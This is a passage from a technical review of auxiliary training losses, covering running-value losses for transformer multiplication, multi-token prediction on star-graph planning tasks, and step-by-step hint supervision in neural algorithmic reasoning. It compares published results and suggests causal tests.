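One clear difference is that the network trained on the running value has a second-layer head that attends at once to all the digits needed to predict digit k, from a₀ to aₖ and from b₀ to bₖ. The network has not yet seen the second number when it processes the first, so this head cannot be collecting finished products from the first number's positions. It may provide another way to compute the answer. If the auxiliary loss was attached to this head, its unusual attention pattern could be a direct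 effect of training it to predict the running value.

Bai and colleagues call the two mechanisms similar but not necessarily the same, and they compared only attention patterns. A causal test would change the running value inside each network and check the output. In 12 × 34, changing the value in column 1 from 10 to 13 should change that column's digit from 0 to 3. If this happened in only one network, the networks would use the running value differently, even if their attention trees looked alike.

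The accuracy scores also come from products similar to those in training, so they don't show whether the networks would behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. Longer numbers would be a severe test. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a transformer trained on three-digit products got 99% of them right but none of the four-digit ones. The networks of Bai and colleagues might fail in the same way. Products with unusually large carries would be a gentler test and would fit the networks' fixed input length.

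### Multiplication without the extra loss

A small change of format can have almost as much effect as the running-value loss. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of zero-padded numbers with up to four digits, oversampling products with many carries. The network got 1% of products right without spaces between the digits and 89% with a space token between them. Two more runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. The only run without spaces lasted 200,000 steps, twice as long as the runs with them, and the network still did not learn the middle digits.

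Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the network a free position to work out the next digit. Without the space, the same position has to both represent one digit and predict the next. But the spaces also nearly double the number of positions, and so the amount of computation. To separate these explanations, they propose putting spaces only in the answer or only in the input, or using a different filler token.

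Another experiment tested whether the network uses the carry. It took pairs of products with the same column sum but different carries, 5 and 10, and copied the activations at the space before the digit from one product to the other. Copying them after the fifth of six layers changed the digit in column 3 to the one implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. In columns 4 to 6, this had only a partial effect, and for column 4 the carry first appeared at a neighbouring position.

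Because the column sums were equal, the patch may have transferred the whole running value and not just the carry. Bai and colleagues had to train their network to predict this running value. A network can therefore learn to use the carry, and perhaps the running value, without an extra loss for either. It is unclear whether the two networks compute these quantities in the same way, because they differ in depth and digit order. The network with spaces writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to compute carries from columns it has not yet written.

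Other studies got ordinary training to work with different data. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers with one to five digits. They padded the numbers with zeros and reversed the digits of the answer. Padding alone raised accuracy on four-digit products from 8% to 73%, reversing alone raised it to 28%, and using both raised it to 100%. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used similar formatting with numbers of up to eight digits in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The table compares these results with others for four-digit products. None of the networks was trained on intermediate steps or with a loss on intermediate values.

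| Study | Network | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 or 12 layers | 80,800 four-digit products | 1% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, pretrained | 808,000 four-digit products | 29% |
| *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* | Small GPT-style model | Products of two- to four-digit numbers | 80.5% |
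| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers, with spaces | 1 million products, up to four digits | 78–89% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 Small architecture | 300,000 products, up to five digits | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 Small architecture | 10 million products, up to eight digits | 100% |

The amount of four-digit data cannot explain these differences. Shen and colleagues chose the length of each number at random, so only about 12,000 of their examples would have involved multiplying two four-digit numbers, far fewer than Bai and colleagues used. However, Shen and colleagues went through their data 300 times and used a much larger network.

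Wu and colleagues also tested whether a network has to learn to store values for later use. They blocked the gradient from each prediction to the computations at earlier positions, so training did not reward the network for computing a value early for use in a later digit. The network still got all the four-digit products right, but its accuracy on products of a four-digit and a five-digit number fell from 100% to 70%. The stored products that Bai and colleagues describe may therefore be essential in a two-layer network but less important in one with 12 layers.

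### Easy examples instead of an extra loss

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, separated the effects of several changes on five-digit products. Their easy examples had a second number with only one digit that could differ from zero, such as 57257 × 00002. A single-layer network scored 0%, and neither reversing the answer nor adding easy examples helped by itself. The other results were:

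| Changes to the network or data | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and more easy examples | 64.9% |
| More layers, reversed answers and more easy examples | 99.9% |

The easy examples made the largest difference once the network had enough layers. They resemble the control in the two-weight model, which replaced the auxiliary loss with an ordinary example. The answer to 57257 × 00002 is one of the partial products the network needs for a longer multiplication. The main loss can therefore train the network to compute an intermediate value if that value is the answer to an easier problem.

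A later paper makes the role of the easy examples less certain. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 99.9% for more layers and reversed answers, without mentioning easy examples. The earlier paper gives 8.7% for that combination. Several other figures are the same in both papers, so the 99.9% may also come from training with easy examples.

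Larger models can also learn to multiply with ordinary training. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023) reports almost 100% accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic for a model with two billion parameters, given enough training data. On four-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues list its accuracy as 95%, compared with 80% for a version with 100 million parameters. Bai and colleagues cite the 95% as a sign that even a large model levels off below perfect accuracy, but it is also evidence that ordinary training can find most of the solution.

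### Very slow or never?

Bai and colleagues conclude that their ordinary network is stuck in a local optimum, a point where every small change to the weights increases the loss. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, an article about their work, makes the stronger claim that the network lacks an architecture for storing intermediate results and would stay stuck no matter how long it trained or how large it became.

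The same two-layer network succeeds with the other training methods, so the architecture cannot be the problem. But the evidence on training time is limited. Implicit chain of thought needed 13 passes through the data, and ordinary training had not succeeded after 60, so the experiment rules out only a speed-up of less than about five times. The written steps also made the examples longer, so the difference in computing time is smaller. The ordinary multiplication network was trained on fewer than five million examples, counting repeats, while the modular-addition network in the section on grokking was trained on about 38 million before it generalised.

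Satariyan and colleagues' run without spaces is stronger evidence of a lasting obstacle. The middle digits still had not improved after about 26 million examples, counting repeats, but this was a single run with one architecture.

A network whose loss has stopped falling may be in a local optimum, or it may be on a plateau, where some small changes to the weights would lower the loss, but so slightly that training takes a very long time to escape. Bai and colleagues found that the middle digits continued to produce gradients while their loss stayed flat. This fits a plateau but does not rule out a local optimum, because training uses small batches of examples, and the gradients of separate batches can be large even when they cancel out over the whole dataset.

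Several experiments could help distinguish a very slow route from a missing one:

- Researchers could measure how training time grows with the length of the numbers. Ordinary training can learn three-digit products, so a steady increase from two digits to three would suggest how long four digits might take.
- They could search for a path from the failed network's weights to those of a successful one along which the loss never rises. Finding one would show that the failed network is not trapped, although ordinary training might still be unlikely to follow it.
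- They could train many networks from different random weights and with different learning rates. If a few succeeded, the extra loss would be making a rare outcome common.

Showing that ordinary training never finds a solution requires a mathematical argument about a particular task and network, such as a proof that the gradient points away from that solution.

Even if ordinary training never succeeded, that would not show that the extra loss changes how a successful network multiplies, because the ordinary network would have no working method to compare. The format with spaces allows a better comparison because networks can learn the task in that format without the running-value loss. Researchers could train some networks with the loss and some without it, select those with equal accuracy, and patch the carry in both groups.

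## Does predicting several tokens ahead change how a model plans?

To help a network multiply, researchers had to know in advance that it should compute the running value. Multi-token prediction (MTP) doesn't require them to know what the model should compute, because its extra targets are later tokens of the same training text. Developers have used it to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its advocates argue that it helps models plan, which here means taking later steps into account before writing the next token.

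On small path-finding puzzles, multi-token prediction (MTP) can turn a network that guesses into one that appears to search backwards from the goal. In large language models, MTP improves some benchmark scores, but those gains could also come from learning the same skills sooner.

For a training text with the true tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss for ordinary next-token prediction (NTP) is:

L_NTP = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

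MTP averages this loss over the next k tokens, with a separate head for each distance m:

L_MTP = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m from 1 to k

When k = 1, multi-token prediction is the same as next-token prediction. Apart from the factor 1/k, the multi-token loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus k − 1 auxiliary losses, each with weight λ = 1. The auxiliary losses use the same data, but they make the model predict xₜ₊₂ before it has seen xₜ₊₁.

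In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024), all the prediction heads share a trunk of transformer layers. After training, developers can drop every head except the one for the next token, or use the others to draft several tokens at once and speed up generation. To keep the number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the trunk for each head they added. Without its extra heads, the multi-token model is therefore shallower than the next-token model it is compared with.

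### A puzzle on which ordinary training fails

In a star graph, several arms lead away from a central start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and goal, and the model has to write the path between them. For example, if the start is 3, the goal is 0, and the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the correct path is 3-6-0.

The only hard choice is the first one, between 7 and 6. A forward search has to follow the arms to their ends to see which one reaches the goal. A backward search is easier because only one edge leads into the goal, 0, and it comes from 6.

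Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained models with next-token prediction on 200,000 graphs that had the same shape but different node numbers. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing. This happened with a small transformer trained from scratch, with a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, a recurrent architecture. To rule out grokking, the researchers trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data.

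Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the true tokens that the model sees during training. When it has to predict the node after 3-6, it only needs to find the edge that starts with 6. The same is true of every node except the first, so the model can learn to follow the revealed path without using the goal. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they gave trained models a random neighbour of the start as the first node. The models almost always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many arms.

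Unlike most shortcuts, this one is the correct rule for the later steps. It does harm because, once the model has learned it, the later nodes produce almost no gradient, so the model can learn to search only from the first node. Learning from that node is hard because finding it takes a chain of lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the result useless. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one of 10,000 combinations might work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

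Changing the format removes the difficulty, as it did in multiplication. When the models had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task with the ordinary loss, so the failure does not come from a lack of capacity.

The researchers also tried "teacherless" training, in which dummy tokens replace the true path in the input and the model must predict the whole path from the prompt. In most cases the models could not even fit the training data, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently. On some easier graphs, however, the models generalised well. In one such case, accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as it would if the model worked backwards from the goal.

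### What one more token adds

Multi-token prediction (MTP) is a milder change than teacherless training, since the true tokens stay in the input and the model generates its answer in the usual way. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared it with next-token prediction (NTP) on star graphs with two arms and five-node paths. NTP's accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Predicting one more token reached 100% with 500,000 training examples.

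Other studies had less success with MTP. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with one extra head failed on two-armed graphs with path lengths of 6 and 8. Even four extra heads did not solve the longer graph. The MTP models in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) predicted far enough ahead to include the goal, but they did not solve all of their graphs either. Longer paths are harder, and the amount of data may also explain part of the disagreement. Teoh and colleagues used 200,000 examples, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments MTP's advantage emerged only as the training set grew.

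Huang and colleagues then asked whether MTP helps only because it weakens the shortcut. They built a task on binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node, so the revealed nodes no longer determine the next one. MTP still did better in most settings, particularly with little data or a small network, so the shortcut is not the whole explanation. But NTP also learned the tree task, and its accuracy rose with more data and larger networks. The accuracy curves on trees are therefore compatible with MTP and NTP networks learning the same method at different rates.

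Two further tasks gave very different results. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to seven variables so that 45 logical conditions all hold. The table shows the accuracy Huang and colleagues report for each number of predicted tokens.

| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (NTP) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
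| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The small gain on Countdown may be specific to this set-up. In another version of the task, Teoh and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 33.1% with NTP to 57.3% when the model also predicted eight further tokens. Most of the false equations they found came in the last step, which suggests that the models detected too late that they could not reach the target and then wrote an equation that forced the right number.

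### A circuit that searches backwards

To explain the star-graph result, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with two attention layers on the smallest version of the task, with two arms and three-node paths. The example above becomes a sequence of ten tokens:

3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3

The first eight are the edges, the ninth is the goal and the tenth is the start. From the tenth position, the model has to predict 6. The proposed circuit does this in two steps:

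1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. Position 10 thus collects the goal, 0, from position 9. Position 4, which holds the 0 of the edge 6→0, collects the 6 from position 3.
2. In the second layer, position 10 looks for another copy of the 0 it has collected. It finds one at position 4 and takes over what that position collected, which is 6.

The circuit starts at the goal and follows an edge backwards. In symbols, let each row of Z stand for one token, let S₁ contain the first layer's attention weights, and let s₁ and s₂ be the attention weights of the last position in the two layers. The outputs are

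f_main = s₂·S₁·Z and f_aux = s₁·Z

The main head predicts the middle node from the second layer's output. The auxiliary head predicts the token after that, which is the goal, using only the first layer's output.

Three theorems relate training to this circuit. Under the first, the gradients of both the auxiliary loss and the main loss on the middle node are zero when the attention follows the two steps exactly. Huang and colleagues also construct weights that approximate this attention arbitrarily closely. A parameter γ controls how sharp the attention is, and both losses shrink in proportion to e^(−γ). The solution is therefore available under either objective, and the question is whether training finds it.

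The second theorem shows that training in two stages does find it. Stage one uses only the auxiliary loss and trains only the first layer's positional weights, one for each distance back that a position can attend. The goal is always one position back, but it appears at any given position in the edge list only some of the time. The gap between the weight for one position back and every other weight therefore grows without limit, and each position comes to attend only to its predecessor. Stage two freezes the first layer and trains the second on the middle node. The second layer learns to match identical tokens and to ignore the copy of the goal at position 9.

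The third theorem concerns NTP at the very start of training. Averaged over random graphs with sequences of length T, the slope of the main loss with respect to w(1) is proportional to

1/T² − 1/((T − 1)²(T − 2))

For T = 10 this is 1/100 − 1/648, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers w(1), the weight that must be large for the circuit to work. This happens because an untrained second layer attends equally to all positions, so the main head receives an average of everything the first layer has collected. The quickest way to improve that average is to attend to positions that might hold the middle node, and the position just before the last one never does because it always holds the goal.

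The auxiliary loss avoids this problem because its gradient reaches the first layer without passing through the untrained second layer. Huang and colleagues call this "gradient decoupling".

### How far the theorems reach

The proofs depend on strong simplifications. The network has no multilayer perceptrons, many of its weights stay fixed at zero, and the two stages train separately, whereas real multi-token prediction training uses all the losses at once. The theorem about next-token prediction covers only the initial gradient, so it doesn't show whether the circuit would form very slowly or never.

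The circuit also solves only the hard step. Once the model has written 6, that token replaces 3 as the last token in the sequence. The first layer still collects 0 from position 9, so the circuit outputs 6 again and the path becomes 3-6-6. Huang and colleagues prove this. The loss on that step grows with γ while its gradient vanishes, which contradicts their claim elsewhere that the total loss becomes negligible. A complete solution needs another rule for the easy last step.

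In the three-node task, the extra head's target is the goal, which is already in the prompt at a fixed position. The auxiliary loss therefore trains the first layer to copy a token, which happens to be half of the backward search. The main experiments use five-node paths, where the goal is four nodes beyond the start. There, a model that predicts one extra token doesn't have to predict the goal when it makes the hard choice, only further along the path. The theorems therefore don't explain the most striking result, the jump from 50% to 100%. The copying explanation could be tested by replacing multi-token prediction with a loss that trains an early layer only to copy the goal. If that worked as well, predicting future tokens would not be essential.

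Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer, trained on a million graphs with five arms and five-node paths. With next-token prediction (NTP), the network got 97% of the training examples right but only 20% of the test examples, which is chance level for five arms. When trained with multi-token prediction (MTP) to predict three tokens, it got 100% of both right. At the hard choice, the NTP network attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8, while the MTP network attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4.

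This fits a backward search, but the evidence is attention weights averaged over all eight heads in a layer. Any network that solves the task must use the goal somehow, and the comparison is with a network that has not learned to choose an arm. Activation patching could test the idea more strongly. If the network works backwards, replacing the activations that encode the goal with those from a prompt with a different goal should make it choose a different arm. Patching the intermediate nodes in successive layers could then show whether it traces the path one edge at a time.

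### Learning missing connections instead of a search

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation, based on a different task. The prompts don't list the graph's edges, so the model has to learn a single fixed graph from example paths and store it in its weights. It then has to find paths between pairs of nodes that were never the start and target of a training path.

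In their one-layer model, the score for moving from the current node i to node k on the way to target j is

score(k) = M(i, k) + V(j, k)

where M records which nodes are neighbours and V records which nodes can reach the target. To predict one node further ahead, the model multiplies these scores by a "transfer" matrix. The theorems of Zhong and colleagues describe the direction of the gradients. The transfer matrix learns which nodes are neighbours, and the extra loss then changes M and V through it.

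Suppose a training path to j goes from i through a to b, and another node, k, also has an edge to b. The loss on predicting b two steps ahead does not distinguish a from k, since both lead to b. Training on it therefore raises V(j, k), which is correct because k can reach j through b, even if no training path showed this. But it also raises M(i, k), although i and k may not be neighbours. In experiments, the benefit of filling in true connections missing from the data outweighed the harm of adding some false ones.

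In this account, the model uses the same algorithm with or without the extra loss. It adds a neighbour score to a reachability score and picks the best node. The extra loss changes only the knowledge stored in the two matrices. Zhong and colleagues also fix the attention on the target by hand, so MTP cannot change where the model attends. The backward-search circuit, by contrast, consists entirely of attention patterns. The two theories are compatible, but they suggest that the effect of MTP depends on whether a task requires searching the prompt or recalling stored facts.

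### Larger models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. The small MTP models did worse than the NTP models, but at 13 billion parameters the MTP model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of programming tasks. When the researchers removed the extra heads from a seven-billion-parameter MTP model and fine-tuned it with the ordinary loss, it still did better on competition problems than a model trained with NTP throughout, so MTP must have changed something useful in the shared trunk.

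Outside programming, the results were weaker. For seven-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text, predicting two tokens did not improve scores on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four lowered them slightly. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model scored higher than the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but lower after 500 billion. Teoh and colleagues also found no benefit on multiple-choice tests, where models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.8% with next-token prediction and 58.7% with multi-token prediction. The multi-token models were also slightly worse at predicting the next token.

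An experiment on induction, a simpler skill, gives a clue to what changes with model size. Induction means continuing a pattern by copying, so if a text contains "AB" and later "A", the model predicts "B". Gloeckle and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, replaced the characters' names in the test stories with random two-token names, and measured how well the models completed a name that had already appeared. Training to predict two tokens greatly improved this skill in models of up to 30 million parameters, but gave no advantage in models of 100 million or more. When the training data consisted mostly of books, from which models learn induction early, only the two smallest models benefited.

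The extra loss seems to have the same effect on induction as a larger model or better data, and the results show no evidence of a different mechanism. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that multi-token prediction still helps larger models with more complex kinds of reasoning, which could explain why the gains on code grow with model size while the gain on induction vanishes. If so, the gains on code might also vanish in even larger models.

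A test on unfamiliar inputs points more towards a real difference. The same researchers trained models on polynomial arithmetic with up to five operations per expression, then tested them on longer expressions. MTP improved accuracy on the longer expressions more than a threefold increase in model size did, although accuracy remained low. They ran each configuration only twice.

Gloeckle and colleagues also offer an explanation that involves no planning circuit. Some tokens are "choice points", which are hard to predict and determine what follows. When a model predicts n tokens at each position, a choice point affects the predictions of the tokens that depend on it as well as its own. By their count, it receives a weight of n(n + 1)/2 in the loss, compared with n for an inconsequential token (10 versus 4 when n = 4). MTP may therefore work partly by training the model more heavily on choice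 points. A useful control would be an NTP model whose loss gives extra weight to the same tokens.

An extra head may also partly read out information the model would contain without it. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the observation that ordinary language models already hold a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. To show that MTP changes planning in a large model, researchers would need to compare equally accurate models trained with and without MTP, and test whether altering the information about later tokens changes the next token in one but not the other.

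### Predicting summaries and hidden states

A few extra tokens may not reach the part of the text that matters, so Mahajan and colleagues instead train one extra head to predict a summary of the text ahead. Their simplest summary lists which tokens will appear in a long stretch of that text, but not their order. With this target, a model solved both of the star graphs on which MTP had failed.

A list of all later tokens includes many that the model cannot predict, so Mahajan and colleagues also use a learned summary, taken from the hidden state of a second language model that reads the text from right to left. They tested it on a task in which the model writes groups of related nodes, with the parent of each group last. All the training methods eventually reached perfect consistency, but the learned summary reached it sooner than next-token prediction, so it seems to have only sped up learning.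 In language models with eight billion parameters, the summary improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks by up to 5% over next-token prediction and over multi-token prediction with only one extra head.

During training, Teoh and colleagues use a small side network to predict the model's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, each hidden state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. Next-token prediction alone does not guarantee this, because a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens.

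The losses were compared on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. All the models made only legal turns on routes like those in their training data, which makes the comparison fair.

| Measure | NTP | MTP | Next hidden state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal turns on familiar routes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
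| Same continuation after different routes to one place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the hidden states | 160 | 58 | 53 |

MTP made the model much better at recovering from detours and cut the effective number of dimensions in its representations by almost two thirds. These results suggest that MTP changed the model's internal representation in a way that matters on unfamiliar inputs. But a model that represented the city as a map should treat two routes as equivalent once they have reached the same intersection with the same destination, and the MTP model did so no more often than the NTP model. A variant that predicts several tokens jointly increased the number of dimensions to 216, so predicting several tokens does not always make representations more compact. Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the representations, so it remains unclear how the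 models navigate.

In one of their experiments, an auxiliary objective produced a better algorithm in a small side network than in the transformer it was supposed to improve. They trained two-layer transformers to track reshuffles of five objects, using sequences of 12 reshuffles. With the hidden-state loss, the transformer became more accurate on sequences up to that length but still failed on longer ones. The side network, run by itself from the first hidden state, was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36. Only the side network had learned an update rule that it could apply repeatedly, and developers would normally discard that network after training.

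## Do step-by-step targets make a network follow the steps?

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out textbook algorithms. They know every intermediate state of the algorithm in advance, so they can use these states as training targets and then check whether the network goes through them.

Standard networks usually don't follow the steps closely. Step-by-step targets often lower accuracy on large inputs, and the networks can reach the answer by a different method. Some networks follow the steps exactly, but their architecture lets them carry little more than the algorithm's states from one step to the next. One such network still could not sort until its designers added a loss on a single yes-or-no question.

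### What the hints contain

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 algorithms for sorting, searching, path-finding and other tasks. Each training example contains an input, the correct output and "hints", which record the algorithm's state after every step. Networks train on inputs with 16 elements, and the main test uses inputs with 64.

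Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers one at a time and slots each into its place among the earlier ones:

5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

The hints give the current order, the position of the number being inserted and the place where it belongs. The order is a set of pointers from each number to the one before it, and the correct output is the final set. Only the hints distinguish insertion sort from other sorting algorithms.

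The benchmark's main models are graph neural networks. Each element of the input is a node with its own vector, and at each step the nodes exchange messages and update their vectors. One step of the network corresponds to one step of the algorithm. After each step, small decoders predict the next hints from the vectors, and after the last step another decoder predicts the output. The loss is

L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

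where the sum covers all the steps. The hint losses are thus auxiliary losses with λ = 1.

The network also takes its predicted hints as input to the next step, although during training the true hints replace them about half the time. But it carries its vectors from step to step too, and these can contain any information, so it can work out the answer in the vectors even if its hint predictions are poor. Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress in the field, but noted that networks trained on them usually deviate from the target algorithm in subtle ways.

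### Hints often lower accuracy on larger inputs

In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues trained three of the benchmark's networks on all 30 algorithms, with and without hints. The table shows the networks' average scores on the larger test inputs.

| Network | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms on which no hints was better |
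|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MPNN | 51.0% | 60.0% | 22 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.3% | 57.0% | 20 of 30 |
| GAT | 44.7% | 49.5% | 16 of 30 |

However, removing the hints changes more than the loss, because the network no longer feeds its predictions into the next step. PGN also uses the hints to decide which nodes exchange messages, so without them, its nodes exchange no messages on tasks that have no graph of their own.

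Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, kept the feedback path but removed the hint losses, so the network could feed back whatever was useful. It did better than a hint-trained network on 14 of 18 algorithms. On insertion sort with 64 numbers, it scored 90.7%, compared with 75.3% for the hint-trained network and 77.3% for an ordinary network without hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also removed an input that gave each number's original position, which may explain part of the gain. Four of the 14 wins come from a single sorting network, compared with hint-trained networks for four sorting algorithms.

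They then looked at when the predictions for insertion sort settled. Without hints, almost all the pointers reached their final values in the first few steps. The hint-trained network's predictions kept some of the algorithm's sequential order, so the hints affected how its computation proceeded. But the network's hint predictions were poorly connected to its final output. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may learn the hints as a separate task. In that case the hints would resemble the idle target in the two-weight example, which the model fits without using it for the answer.

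They also suggest why hints might do harm. A graph neural network processes all nodes at once, so even a correct sequential algorithm may be a poor match for it.

### Using hints to show what a step can ignore

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, found a more effective use for hints. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that each step of an algorithm depends on only part of its input. For example, bubble sort starts on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3] by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them, so the extra 5 doesn't affect that step.

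Hint-ReLIC adds elements to a training input in a way that leaves the next step unchanged. It then replaces the loss for predicting hints with one that makes the network represent the step in the same way for both inputs. Let fᵢ be the network's vector for the correct hint in the original input, f′ᵢ the matching vector in the enlarged input, and f′ⱼ the vectors for the other possible hints. The main part of the loss is

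−log [exp s(fᵢ, f′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(fᵢ, f′ⱼ)], for all j other than i

where s measures similarity. The loss is low when the matching vectors are similar and the others are not.

Hint-ReLIC roughly tripled the score on heapsort, from 32% to 95%. The table compares it with two controls. One also trains the network to predict hints and, like Hint-ReLIC, adds the reverse of every pointer. The other uses no hints.

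| Algorithm | Ordinary hints | Hints with reversed pointers | No hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 49.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% |
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | 46.5% | 46.3% | 40.8% | 72.2% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 50.4% | 93.2% | 89.7% |

Ordinary hints hurt performance on heapsort so much that they make an unusually weak baseline. Compared with no hints, the gain on heapsort is about 1.4 times. On insertion sort, reversing the pointers accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary hints.

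Like the penalty on irrelevant pixels, the new loss adds information about what the network should ignore, so a fair control would be a network trained on the enlarged inputs as ordinary examples. The scores also don't show whether the network follows the algorithm more closely, because a network that sorts by some other method could benefit from the same loss.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova obtained an even higher sorting score, 98.7%, with a similar loss that favours no particular sorting algorithm. Two lists such as [5, 2, 9] and [6, 1, 7] have their elements in the same relative order, so any algorithm that sorts by comparing elements takes the same steps on both. The loss makes the network's vectors for such lists similar at every step. The gain from Hint-ReLIC on sorting may therefore not depend much on the steps of a specific algorithm.

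### Does the hint-trained network sort by insertion?

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort with hints for 1,000 optimisation steps. The output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss hardly moved. The accuracy of a representative hint was low at all 15 steps of the algorithm.

Next, they applied the output decoder to the network's vectors after each step, as if that step were the last. They did this for 64 sequences of 16 numbers and counted how many already decoded to a fully sorted order:

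| Step | Already sorted in the network | Already sorted by insertion sort |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

Insertion sort places one number per step, so it needs all 15 steps unless the last number is already in place. The network had the complete answer for half of the sequences after four steps, which is strong evidence that its vectors do not track the algorithm's partly sorted lists.

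Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this shortcut learning, but a network that settles its answer early may still have learned a good rule. In this network, every number exchanges messages with every other, and the output is just a pointer from each number to the largest number below it. A network could find all these pointers in parallel, using a rule that would work for lists of any length. The networks that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained without hints also settled their answers early, and they scored higher on lists of 64 numbers than the networks trained with hints.

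Early decoding does not identify which algorithm the network uses, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge. Their training run was also shorter than the benchmark's standard 10,000 optimisation steps, and the hint loss might have fallen later. The hint-trained network in the earlier study trained for up to 10,000 steps and did show some sequential order.

Running the same diagnostics on a network trained without hints would show whether hints delay the answer. The network receives its own hint predictions as input, so researchers could also replace them midway with the hints from a different list. If the final order stayed the same, the network would not be relying on its hint predictions.

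### Comparing a trained network with an exact one

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) used exact versions of two graph algorithms for comparison. They "compiled" the algorithms into the weights of a graph attention network, setting the weights directly instead of training them. The algorithms were breadth-first search (BFS), which explores a graph outwards from a start node, and Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths.

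Saldyt and Kambhampati measured how faithfully a trained network follows an algorithm by how well it predicts the hints and how closely its attention matches that of the compiled network. In networks trained with hints, the predicted hints and the attention both matched the algorithm to some extent in the early steps, then diverged from it. Neither measure was strongly related to accuracy. They conclude that the networks do not use the hints "in the intended way".

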